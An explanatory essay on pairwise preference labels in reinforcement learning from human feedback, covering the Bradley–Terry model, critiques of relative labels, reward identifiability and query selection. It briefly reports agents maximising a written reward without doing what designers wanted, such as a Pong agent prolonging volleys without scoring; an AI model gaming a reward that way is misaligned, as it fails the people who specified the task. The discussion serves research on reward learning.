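# Pairwise preference labels: relative information and the problem of similar trajectories

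## What a pairwise preference label is and what its critics say

A pairwise preference label records which of two behaviours a person prefers. Developers collect such labels to train AI systems towards goals that nobody knows how to write down as a formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and learns to choose actions that earn more reward, so somebody has to write the function that computes it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg: a designer can try a simple reward function for such a task, but an agent will often maximise it without doing what the designer wanted. Preference-based reinforcement learning avoids this difficulty, or at least moves it elsewhere, by having people compare examples of the agent's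 behaviour and using an algorithm to fit a reward function to their choices.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach to two groups that introduced it independently in 2011. Some early systems relied on hand-coded features and asked people to compare whole trajectories, which are sequences of an agent's states and actions. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, used deep neural networks instead of hand-coded features and asked people to compare segments of trajectories, shown as clips of one to two seconds. They gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work, using less than ten times as much human time.

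Their procedure is still in use. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) follows it to fit preference models to 100,000 comparisons sampled from 500 stored trajectories. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model (a neural network that processes images and text) replaces the person who compares attempts by a simulated robotic arm. Developers also train language models on pairwise labels for whole responses instead of clips.

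### From two clips to a trained agent

One of the tasks Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 was Walker, in which a simulated two-legged robot should move to the right. Early in training, the robot mostly falls over. Suppose that in clip A it lurches half a metre to the right and falls on its face, and in clip B it falls over on the spot. A contractor sees the clips side by side and can choose the left one, the right one, "tie" or "can't tell". The written instructions for Walker gave first priority to movement to the right and used the height of the robot's centre as a tiebreaker, so the contractor picks clip A. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer each query (one question put to a labeller).

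That choice goes into a database together with the two clips. Pressing "tie" gives each clip half the weight, and pressing "can't tell" leaves the pair out of the data. The algorithm then fits a reward model, a neural network that outputs a number based on what the robot observes and does at each moment. The model is fitted so that the clips people chose get higher totals than the clips they rejected. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the robot on those numbers as if they were true rewards. As the robot's behaviour changes, its new trajectories supply new clips for people to compare. The comparisons, the reward fitting and the robot's training all run at the same time.

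Labeling fresh clips during training matters because, when Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and the volleys went on without end. To choose which clips people would compare, a step called query selection, they trained several reward models on different samples of the labels and picked the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks, this method did worse than picking pairs at random.

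With 700 labels, the method performed nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, including Walker. It also used 900 queries, answered in under an hour, to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 labels from people.

### The formula behind the reward model

A choice between two clips is not a number, and the reward model has to produce numbers. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, supplies the link. Write R(A) for the return of clip A, the sum of the rewards along it. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

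$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Suppose the reward model currently gives the lurching fall a return of 1.5 and the fall on the spot a return of 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73 per cent, that a person will choose the lurch. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

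To improve the reward model, the algorithm measures how badly its predictions fit the labels. It uses the cross-entropy loss, which adds up the following quantity over all labelled pairs:

$$-\left[\mu(A)\log P(A \succ B) + \mu(B)\log P(B \succ A)\right]$$

Here μ(A) is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B, and 0.5 for a tie. The contractor's choice of the lurch gives a loss of −log 0.731, or 0.31. The opposite choice would have given a loss of −log 0.269, or 1.31, because the model had assigned it a low probability. A tie would have given a loss of 0.81, which the algorithm could lower to 0.69, the minimum for a tie, by giving the two falls equal returns. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the total loss.

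Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time, because people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. Without this correction, the formula makes mistakes vanishingly rare as the gap between two clips widens. In the example, the correction lowers the predicted 73 per cent to about 71, and no prediction can exceed 95 per cent, however wide the gap.

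### Why comparisons and not scores

A person could instead have scored each clip out of ten. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons mainly because they found that people could compare clips consistently far more easily than they could score them, especially in the robotics tasks and for novel behaviours such as the backflip. They report this from their experience on the project and give no figures.

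The researchers used a program to supply the true total reward of each segment. They fitted one reward model to these totals and another to comparisons computed from the same rewards, then trained agents with each model. Comparisons worked much better in the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that the exact totals were hard to predict. In the Atari games, where the researchers had clipped the rewards to a narrow range, neither kind of label was consistently better. The test shows that comparisons can be easier for a network to fit, but it doesn't show whether people are worse at scoring than at comparing, because no person gave a score.

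Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that comparisons may be more consistent because each clip in a pair serves as the standard for the other, while someone judging single clips has to keep the same standard in mind over hundreds of them. In their survey, they list lower bias and greater consistency among the advantages of comparisons, but note that each comparison conveys rather little information.

### The criticism

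White, Wu and colleagues (2024) base their argument in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* on that drawback. They propose that people watch one clip at a time and rate it "bad" or "good", or use a scale with a few more levels. Their objection to pairwise labels, in their review of earlier work, is only two sentences long, but it contains three claims that need different evidence.

White and colleagues argue that when one sample beats another, "it does not necessarily mean that this sample is good". Elsewhere they imagine a user who sees only poor options and has no way to reply, "A is better than B, but they're both bad!" The two falls are an example. The contractor's label puts the lurch above the topple, and a label that put a clean sprint above a stumble would look the same in the database. White and colleagues infer that an algorithm may converge on mediocre behaviour and cannot measure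 how far it still is from what the user wants.

The critics are plainly right about a single label. Adding 100 to the returns of both falls leaves the Bradley–Terry probability at 73 per cent. Christiano and colleagues noted that their method does not determine the position of the rewards, and they shifted the average to zero. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) likewise observes that preferences identify rewards only through differences in return. The dispute is over what follows from this. An agent that has to choose the better of two actions may never need to know whether either is good, and thousands of labels together may contain information that no single label does.

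White and colleagues argue that similar samples are hard for people to compare, "taking more time and potentially yielding inaccurate preference labels". Defenders of pairwise labels have little reason to dispute the claim about accuracy, because their own formula implies it. If the returns of two clips differ by only 0.1, the formula predicts that a person will choose the better clip 52.5 per cent of the time, which is barely better than chance. It does not predict how long the choice will take, and a slow answer may still be correct. Whether real labellers behave as the formula predicts, and how much their errors harm the reward model, are empirical questions. White and colleagues ran a user study, but they designed it to compare ratings with preferences, not easy pairs with hard ones.

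The critics' remaining claim is a concession that in some domains "sampled pairs may be selected carefully to infer global information", meaning information about quality that holds beyond the pair in question. They name no such domain and describe no method of selection, but one is easy to imagine. The contractor could compare each fall with a recording of a robot that walks competently. The two labels would place both falls below a known standard, which comparing the falls with each other could not do. If such pairs are easy to find, the complaint that preferred behaviour may be bad matters much less in practice.

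### What "similar" can mean

White and colleagues write of "similar samples" in one place and of trajectories that are of similar quality or incomparable in another. These are different conditions, and any of them could make a labeller hesitate between two falls.

The two clips may look alike. If the robot falls forward in both but its centre moves a centimetre further to the right in one, that clip is better by the contractor's instructions, but the contractor may not see the difference. Clips that look alike can still differ substantially in return. The original reward functions for the robotics tasks penalised large joint torques, which nobody can see in a video, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty. A "tie" between clips that look alike also doesn't show that they are equally good. In a series of a hundred falls, each a centimetre longer than the last, a viewer may call every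 neighbouring pair a tie but easily tell the first fall from the hundredth. If each tie meant exact equality, the first and the last would have to be equal too.

In other pairs, the clips look quite different but are equally good or equally bad. For example, the robot may pitch forwards in one and tip over backwards in the other, getting nowhere in either. Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) argue in *DAPPER*, which presents a method for teaching four-legged robots to walk, that a person may struggle to choose between trajectories that are similarly undesirable or equally good, even when they are easy to tell apart.

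Researchers have not agreed on how to handle two equally bad clips. The 2017 instructions warned of "a lot of ties" where a pendulum had fallen, and reserved "can't tell" for clips that the contractor could not see properly or make sense of. The benchmark in *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) instead uses scripted teachers, programs that stand in for human labellers and answer from a known reward function. One version of the teacher discards any pair in which both returns are below a threshold, on the reasoning that a person would call two clips incomparable if neither showed the desired behaviour. Another records a tie whenever two returns are close enough. Suppose a teacher applied both rules, with a threshold of 2 and a tie margin of 0.5. It would discard two falls with returns of 1.0 and 1.2, and record a tie between two good runs with returns of 8.0 and 8.2. The teacher discards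 the falls because their returns are low, but the reward model never receives that information.

Other clips are hard to compare because they are good or bad in different ways. In one clip, the robot might travel two metres and then crash hard enough to break a real machine, while in the other it sinks gently to the ground after half a step. A labeller may see every detail of both and still not know how much extra distance would make up for a broken robot. Philosophers discuss such cases as incommensurability. In one sense described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, two items are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. A small improvement to one clip helps to distinguish this from a real tie. If the two clips were exactly equal, the labeller should prefer the first once the robot travels another ten centimetres before crashing.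 If the labeller still can't choose, the clips were probably not equal. The test works only if the labeller can see the improvement. Otherwise, it has the same problem as clips that look alike.

The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this last possibility, because any two returns are either equal or unequal. Instructions can also hide it. The Walker guide ranked distance above height, which settled in advance how contractors should trade one against the other. Experiments with such a guide can show how people handle small differences, but offer few chances to observe a genuine conflict between two goods.

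Labelling interfaces often make the three cases even harder to tell apart. Kaufmann and colleagues found that many studies let people report incomparability, uncertainty or perceived similarity, and that researchers commonly record these answers as equal preference. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* describes a single option for "no discernible preference". A labeller who chose it for two falls might have missed a difference, judged the falls equally bad, or given up on weighing distance against damage, but the stored label would be the same.

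## Theory: what comparisons leave unknown about quality

Suppose that three recordings of the Walker robot have returns of 1, 2 and 3. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeller prefers the second to the first 73 per cent of the time, the third to the second 73 per cent of the time, and the third to the first 88 per cent of the time. Subtracting 10 from every return gives −9, −8 and −7, but the percentages stay the same because the model uses only the differences between returns. Even a million labels would fit both sets of returns equally well. If the owner would rather switch the robot off than accept a return below zero, all three recordings are acceptable under the first set and none are under the second.

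Theorists usually remove this freedom by convention. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) defines the reward as a weighted sum of known features and requires the weights to sum to zero. The convention makes the estimate unique, but it provides no evidence about whether any response is good.

### When the constant does no harm

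An agent that has to pick one of the three recorded behaviours will pick the third on either set of returns. The same reasoning applies to policies, the rules by which agents choose their actions, if episodes have a fixed length. Adding a constant c to the reward for each step adds c times the number of steps to a trajectory's return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that if all trajectories from a given state have the same length, they all gain the same amount and the best policies stay the best.

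Comparisons determine the scores of language model responses even less, because labellers normally compare two responses to the same prompt. A different constant can therefore be added to the scores for each prompt without changing any comparison. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that these constants don't affect which model a developer should prefer. A model has to respond to every prompt it receives, so adding 50 points to every possible response to one prompt raises all models' totals equally.

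### When it does

Episodes often end early, for example when a robot reaches a finish line. Suppose that trajectory A earns 5 in 10 steps and then ends, while trajectory B earns 3 in 100 steps of shuffling, so A is better. Adding 0.1 to the reward for every step raises A's return to 6 and B's to 13, which gives an agent trained on the shifted rewards an incentive to shuffle. Any shift above about 0.022 per step reverses the order.

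Labels on clips of equal length cannot reveal the shift. If each trajectory earns its reward at an even rate, a ten-step clip from A has a total reward of 5 and a ten-step clip from B has 0.3. After the shift, the totals are 6 and 1.3. The gap is 4.7 in both cases, so the formula predicts that 99 per cent of labellers will choose A's clip either way. A label on the two whole trajectories would be far more informative, but a system that shows people only one- or two-second clips never collects one. The formula gives A an 88 per cent chance of winning that comparison before the shift and less than 0.1 per cent after it.

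Knox and colleagues describe a more drastic reversal. An agent in a grid world loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so it should get there quickly. If 2 is added to every reward, the agent gains 1 point per step, so it should avoid the goal forever. They report that, unless they added a stopgap, reward models fitted in the standard way led to catastrophically poor performance in grid worlds that end at a goal, with both simulated and human labels.

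They suggest that this problem may partly explain why researchers so often make every episode the same length. Software can also enforce this practice. According to imitation's *Preference Comparisons*, the documentation for an open-source implementation of the 2017 method, the program stops with an error by default if trajectories differ in length. The documentation gives a different reason, that the moment an episode ends can leak information about the reward and confound the evaluation.

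Starting positions create a similar difficulty. Suppose the robot begins some episodes standing and others lying on its back, and labellers compare only attempts that began in the same position. Adding 50 to every return from the lying start changes no predicted label, and the agent can still learn the best way to get up. But an engineer who used the returns to decide which start needs more practice could easily choose the wrong one. For the same reason, if a reward model gives a sonnet 4 and some tax advice 2, the sonnet is not necessarily better of its kind. Zhu and colleagues note that their results extend easily to comparisons between responses to different prompts. Such comparisons would fix the prompts' constants relative to one another, leaving one unknown constant for the whole collection, but many people would struggle to say whether a sonnet is better than tax advice.

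The problem arises partly from assuming that people judge a clip by its return. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge it by regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible from the same starting state. In the grid world, an agent that takes two steps towards the goal and an agent that takes two steps away both have a return of −2. The Bradley–Terry model on returns predicts an even split, while the regret model predicts that people will favour the first clip. If each step earned 1 point instead, an agent that had moved towards the goal without reaching it could still turn back without losing reward, so the regret model would predict an even split. Labels based on regret therefore contain information about the per-step constant, and Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited supply of them determines the set of best policies.

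The proof assumes that labellers can recognise optimal behaviour, which is hard for somebody new to a task. Regret still predicted the choices of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers better than return did in a grid-world delivery game. But *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) shows that when two clips share a starting state, its value cancels out of the difference in regret, so the pair gives no direct information about how good that state was.

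### Order and strength of preference

Comparisons can also leave unknown how much better one recording is than another. A labeller who always chose the recording with the higher return would give the same labels for returns of 1, 2 and 3 as for returns of 1, 2 and 100. The labels would determine only the order of the recordings. Economists call information about order ordinal and information about the size of differences cardinal.

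Real labellers disagree with each other and with themselves, and the Bradley–Terry model treats the disagreement as a measure of size. If p is the share of labellers who choose A over B, the formula rearranges to

$$R(A) - R(B) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 73 of 100 labellers choose A, the estimated gap is about 1, and if 88 choose A, it is about 2. If all 100 choose A, no finite gap fits best, and the estimate grows without limit unless the designer limits it. Large gaps are hard to estimate because labellers so rarely choose B. At a gap of 10, the formula predicts that they choose B about once in 22,000 comparisons, so no realistic number of labels could distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 98.

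The sizes of the differences between returns matter when chance affects the outcome. Suppose an agent that maximises its expected return can choose between a certain return of 2 and an even chance of 1 or 3. The gamble also has an average return of 2, so the agent has no reason to favour either option. If the even chance is of 1 or 100, the average is 50.5 and the agent should take the gamble. The perfectly consistent labeller ranks the outcomes identically in both cases, so the agent cannot learn from those labels which case it faces.

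Knox and colleagues give an example in which the best choice depends on the size of a prize. A safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning the prize or losing 10. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. The ranking of outcomes is the same in both cases, with winning first, the safe outcome second and losing last.

They also construct a problem with no randomness. For example, suppose a robot can finish either in one step with a penalty of 2 or in two steps with a penalty of 0.9 each. The two-step route is better because its total penalty is 1.8. If each of its steps had a penalty of 1.1, the total would be 2.2 and the single step would be better. A labeller comparing one-step clips will prefer the step with the smaller penalty in both cases, so ranking short clips correctly is not enough to rank the trajectories that contain them.

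Many data sets have only one label for each pair, so disagreement between labels can't be measured. *Binary Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) derives the rewards that best fit such data when rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and no combination of state and action occurs twice. Every step of a chosen trajectory gets +1, and every step of a rejected one gets −1. The robot that lurched half a metre before falling on its face therefore gets the maximum reward at every step. A neural network can do better because it has to give similar clips similar rewards, so single labels on many similar pairs can substitute for many labels on one pair.

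Xu and colleagues gave the +1s and −1s to standard algorithms that learn from stored data. Even though the labels are crude, in many of their benchmark tests the resulting policies performed about as well as policies trained on the true rewards. When a step appears in both chosen and rejected trajectories, the algorithm in effect averages its labels, which restores some of the gradation that a single label lacks.

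### What an unlimited supply of labels would determine

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, by Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), is the most systematic treatment of these ambiguities. For each kind of data, they group all the reward functions that would produce the same data, however much was collected. They then check whether the functions in a group also agree on what the designer wants to compute. If every function in the group has the same optimal policies, for example, a designer who only wants an optimal policy can ignore the ambiguity.

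Noise-free comparisons fail this test in environments that involve chance. Skalse and colleagues prove that such labels never determine the scale of the rewards. In some environments, the labels are also consistent with any change to the rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero, so they can be the same whether a prize is worth 11 or 9.

Labels with Bradley–Terry noise determine more about the reward than error-free labels do, because how often labellers err depends on the size of the gap between the two returns. Skalse and colleagues prove that an unlimited supply of these labels determines the reward for every transition that can occur in the environment, provided that people compare trajectory fragments of every possible length, including zero. The labels determine even the additive constant, because an empty fragment has a return of zero. If 18 per cent of labellers prefer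 a clip to the empty fragment, for example, the clip's return must be about −1.5. An empty fragment would be hard to show to labellers, but a recording of known quality could serve a similar purpose.

If people compare only whole trajectories from the start of an episode, some freedom remains. The data cannot distinguish a reward function r from a second function

$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

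where the agent moves from state s to state s′ by action a, γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards, and Φ assigns a number to each state. The function Φ must be zero in states where the episode has ended and must have the same value, k, in every starting state. The agent in effect collects a bonus on entering each state and pays it back on leaving. Summed along a trajectory with the discounting, everything cancels except the first payment, so every return falls by k, whatever the trajectory's length. This freedom is harmless for finding the best policy, unlike the constant per step that equal-length clips leave open.

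Labellers who never make errors could also reveal the size of gaps by answering questions about gambles. For example, a labeller might choose between seeing the robot's middle performance for certain and tossing a coin between its best and worst. Skalse and colleagues show that consistent answers to all such questions determine every return up to a constant and a choice of scale, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory. These answers are still comparisons, and they do not show whether any performance is good. The relativity of labels and their omission of strength are therefore separate problems, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

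All these theorems assume unlimited data and labellers who behave exactly as the model specifies. The results depend heavily on the second assumption. Skalse and colleagues caution that many other kinds of labelling error would not reveal the size of a gap. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that if the curve relating gaps to choice frequencies is unknown, the best policy can be impossible to determine, even when only two curves are possible. The labels also don't determine the reward for transitions that never occur in the environment where they are collected. If the robot trains on flat ground, even unlimited labels would not determine the reward for falling downstairs.

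### Strength of preference in language models

The problem of the gamble also arises when training a language model, because one model has to serve many prompts. Whitfill and Slocum imagine a model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt and a rival with slightly better style on two others. The rival wins two of the three comparisons. But if the medical correction is worth 100 and each stylistic improvement 0.2, the first model is much better overall.

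The example can be extended to an impossibility theorem, which states that no algorithm that uses only ordinal comparisons can always find the preferred model among those that training could produce. If two models are each better on one of two prompts, two developers can agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparison data will be identical, so any such algorithm has to recommend the same model to both, and it will be wrong for one of them.

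The theorem matters only if improving some responses makes others worse. Whitfill and Slocum looked for such trade-offs in a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They tracked 100 held-out examples. The overall loss fell, but the loss on 27 of these examples ended higher than it started.

Whitfill and Slocum argue that how often people choose one response over another is a poor guide to the importance of the difference. This answers a possible defence of Bradley–Terry, that the theorem counts only the direction of each choice and ignores its frequency. Nearly everybody will prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Both pairs produce a choice frequency near 100 per cent, so the model assigns them similar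 gaps. Frequency measures how easily people can tell which response is better, which need not match how much the difference matters to them.

When labellers disagree, their choices also don't show how strongly each of them prefers one response. If 60 of 100 labellers choose response X and 40 choose Y, the formula gives a gap of about 0.4 in favour of X. But the 60 may barely care while the 40 care a great deal, in which case Y does more good overall. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the general point that identical comparison data can come from populations whose preferences differ fundamentally in terms of welfare.

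Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked labellers how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five labellers gave answers on more than 25,000 pairs and reported that naming a price added roughly 6 to 10 per cent to the time for each pair. A model trained on the prices predicted held-out prices with 56 per cent less squared error than one trained on the choices alone, though some advantage was to be expected, since only the first was trained on prices.

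The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a person to say which model they preferred overall. An algorithm trained on prices favoured the preferred model in 90 per cent of 401 cases, against 83 per cent for ordinary DPO, which was trained on choices alone. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the price-trained algorithm was right 92 per cent of the time and DPO 33 per cent. The trade-off behind the theorem is therefore real, but ordinal labels were usually enough in this small setting.

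Full training runs gave similar results. On held-out human data, the two methods favoured the preferred response 51.6 and 51.1 per cent of the time. When the researchers weighted each pair by its price, training on prices led by about 4 percentage points.

Scores from people also have drawbacks. In the experiments in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), people who gave scores typically took longer than people who made comparisons, and the order implied by their scores typically contained more errors. Asking labellers to put a price on an improvement may avoid some of that difficulty because they still see both responses. But the price measures only the difference in quality between the responses, so the additive constant remains unknown. A labeller might pay five dollars to replace a terrible answer with a bad one, so a high price doesn't show that either answer is good.

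### Whether relative labels trap an algorithm

White and colleagues worry about mediocre behaviour because an algorithm trained on preferences "may be more easily trapped in a local optimum". A local optimum is a policy that no small change can improve, even though a very different policy would be better. For example, a robot that has learned to hop might be stuck in one if every small change towards walking makes it fall.

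The additive constant alone cannot produce this effect when episodes have a fixed length. Adding the same amount to the value of every policy leaves the local optima unchanged, so hopping is as much of a trap as before. If relative labels do trap algorithms, they must do so in some other way, perhaps because the designer cannot tell from them that the agent's best behaviour so far is poor and that it should explore more widely.

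Wang and colleagues prove that comparisons need not have any such effect. Their method places an interface between the labeller and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface first records one trajectory from an agent that acts at random, to use as a fixed reference. Whenever the algorithm needs a reward for a new trajectory, the interface checks whether all the reward functions still consistent with the labels roughly agree on how that trajectory compares with the reference. If they do, the interface supplies the reward without asking the labeller. Otherwise, the labeller compares the two trajectories repeatedly, and the interface converts the share of wins into a reward and rules out the functions that no longer fit.

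An algorithm that tolerates small reward errors can then, with high probability, find a policy as close to optimal as the designer wants. It needs no more interaction with the environment than it would with true rewards. The reference trajectory does not need to be good, and nobody needs to know how good it is.

The guarantee assumes that the curve relating gaps to choice frequencies is known, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the learning algorithm explores well enough to have its own guarantee. Deep neural networks generally have no such guarantee. The number of queries could also be enormous, because the bound on it grows with the square of 1/α, where α is the lowest slope of the curve over the possible gaps. For the Bradley–Terry curve, the slope is 0.25 at a gap of zero and about 0.00005 at a gap of 10. The theorem shows that relative labels do not inevitably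 trap an algorithm, but it does not settle whether practical systems get stuck more often with comparisons than with ratings.

White and colleagues do not prove their claim, and their experiments do not test it directly. They plot how reward rises during training with each kind of label, but a lower curve can also reflect slower learning or fewer labels. They concede that both methods depend on exploration and will suffer if the agent never produces a good sample. One advantage they see in ratings is that a person can encourage exploration by giving high marks to clips that contain rare states. A person comparing clips could do much the same by choosing the clip with a rare state, if the pair contains one.

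An agent can also settle for poor behaviour because its labels cover too little of what it might do. The Pong agent that learned to prolong volleys without scoring had labels only from the beginning of training, and ratings collected only then might have failed in the same way. Zhu and colleagues analyse stored data and find cases in which a policy that maximises the fitted reward stays clearly worse than the best one, however many comparisons the designer collects. Under the same conditions, a policy that discounts poorly covered actions approaches the best one as the data grow, using relative labels alone. An experimenter trying to isolate the effect that White and colleagues have in mind would have to give comparisons and ratings of the same clips to the same learning algorithm, wait until both agents stopped improving, and then check whether wider exploration let one of them improve further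 more often than the other.

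## Theory: how much a label teaches, from near-identical pairs to well-chosen ones

Skalse and colleagues study what an unlimited supply of labels would determine, but Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with 700 labels. With so few, the choice of pairs matters a great deal. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, calls the small amount of information in each comparison an important limitation and proposes that robots choose their questions to compensate. Fisher information, a statistical measure of this amount, supports the critics' complaint about similar pairs, but only for one kind of similarity.

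### The information in one label

Suppose a trajectory's return is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and energy use. Let w be the weights and x be trajectory A's features minus trajectory B's, so that w·x is A's return minus B's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a labeller chooses A is p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)).

Let y be 1 if the labeller chooses A and 0 if the labeller chooses B. The logarithm of the probability of that label is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p). As w changes, p changes at the rate p(1 − p)x, so the slope of the logarithm works out at (y − p)x. Differentiating again gives −p(1 − p)xxᵀ. The label y has dropped out, which means that the curvature is the same whichever trajectory the labeller picks. Fisher information is this curvature with its sign reversed:

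$$\mathcal{I}(w) = p(1-p)\,x x^{\top}$$

The outer product xxᵀ is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th feature difference times the j-th. With a single feature, it is x². High curvature means a small change to w makes the observed labels much less probable, so the labels determine w precisely. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) uses the same derivation and sums the contributions of all the chosen pairs. With many labels, the inverse of this sum approximates the variance of the estimated weights.

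The table gives results for one feature with a true weight of 1. The last column shows how many labels on each row's pair would reduce the standard error of the weight, its typical estimation error, to 0.1.

| Feature difference x | Better clip wins | Fisher information per label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.0025 | 40,100 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 509 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 0.439 | 228 |
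| 5 | 99.3% | 0.166 | 602 |

The information per label peaks at a difference of about 2.4. The near-identical pair needs about 176 times as many labels to give the same information as a pair at that peak. Very unequal pairs also teach little, because the answer is nearly certain in advance. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares them to a chess match between a world champion and a novice, which reveals little about either player's ability.

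Similar pairs do just as badly if the aim is only to learn which clip is better. To be right with 95 per cent probability, a majority vote needs about 1,080 independent labels at x = 0.1 but only three at x = 2.4. Xing (2026) proves in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that, when the gap is small, the number of labels any method needs grows at least with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples this minimum.

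A label teaches most about a feature's weight when the two returns differ by 2.4, so the best feature difference is 2.4 for a weight of 1 and 0.24 for a weight of 10. A designer therefore needs a rough estimate of the weights before choosing pairs to improve that estimate.

### Why an unpredictable answer can reveal so little

The label on the pair with x = 0.1 is almost as unpredictable as a coin toss. Its entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability, is 0.998 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. A label helps determine the weight only if different weights predict different answers, so an unpredictable label can still be uninformative. Doubling the weight from 1 to 2 raises the better clip's predicted share from 52.5 to 55.0 per cent at x = 0.1, but from 73 to 88 per cent at x = 1.

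A hundred labels on a near-identical pair estimate the difference in return between the two clips with a standard error of about 0.2, which is as precise as a hundred labels can be. But to get the weight, the algorithm has to divide by the feature difference of 0.1, which multiplies the error by ten and gives a weight of 1 with a standard error of 2. At x = 2.4, a hundred labels estimate the difference in return with a larger standard error, 0.36, but dividing by 2.4 reduces it to 0.15.

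All this assumes that labellers notice whatever difference exists. Xing drops that assumption and writes the log-odds of choosing one item over the other as

$$\eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

where Δ is the difference in return on careful reflection, β is the attention the labeller gives to it, and η is any habit unrelated to quality, such as favouring the clip on the left. If β and η are both zero, the label is a fair coin toss and contains no information about Δ at all. When attention is low but not zero, the information per label shrinks with the square of β.

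A pair can thus split labellers evenly because its items are close in quality or because an important difference is hard to see. A gap of 2.4 with attention of 0.1 and a gap of 0.24 with full attention both give a 56 per cent majority. Xing shows that choices alone cannot distinguish these cases, because the choices depend only on the product of attention and gap. The invisible joint torques in the 2017 robotics tasks are an extreme case. Collecting more labels on such a pair reinforces the algorithm's estimate that the difference is small, so showing the torque on screen would help more.

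### Choosing pairs on which reward models disagree

*S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the 2017 rule of asking about the pairs on which reward models disagree favours the pairs that people find hard to label. In Proposition 1, two segments have true returns that differ by Δ. Each reward model estimates the two returns with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation c, then converts its estimates into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula. According to the proposition, these probabilities vary more from model to model as Δ gets smaller.

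The proof starts from the estimated gap, which is the true gap plus two independent errors. It therefore follows a normal distribution with mean Δ and standard deviation √2 times c. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a distribution of probabilities whose variance has no exact expression, so Mu and colleagues substitute a similar curve that is easier to handle. They obtain

$$\text{Var} \approx \mu(1-\mu)\left(1-\frac{1}{t}\right), \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/t}}, \qquad t=\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi c^2}{4}}$$

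Since t depends only on c, the gap affects the result only through μ(1 − μ), which is largest when Δ is zero. The logistic curve is steepest there, so a given spread of estimated gaps produces the widest spread of probabilities. With c = 1, the standard deviation is 25 percentage points at a gap of 0.1, 18 points at a gap of 2.4, and 8 points at a gap of 5.

The argument depends heavily on the errors being independent. That is plausible for two clips that look different but happen to have similar returns, such as a forward fall and a backward one, but not for near-copies. A neural network usually gives similar outputs for similar inputs, so its errors on two nearly identical clips mostly cancel, and if the clips are identical, every model predicts 50 per cent. Suppose three models give a single feature weights of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. They predict 51.2, 52.5 and 53.7 per cent at x = 0.1, but 77,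 92 and 97 per cent at x = 2.4. Selection by disagreement would choose the pair at x = 2.4.

Proposition 1 therefore explains well why disagreement leads to pairs of similar return, but it does not show that these pairs look alike. Mu and colleagues treat similar returns as a problem because labellers often choose the worse segment in such pairs. To address this, they multiply the disagreement term by another that grows with the difference in predicted return between the two behaviours.

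### Volume removal and mutual information

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) found a more basic flaw in volume removal, then a popular rule for selecting queries in robotics. An algorithm that uses this rule keeps a set of candidate weights, each with a probability. After every answer, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that a person with those weights would have answered that way, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Volume removal selects the query that should remove the most probability, on average, before the rescaling.

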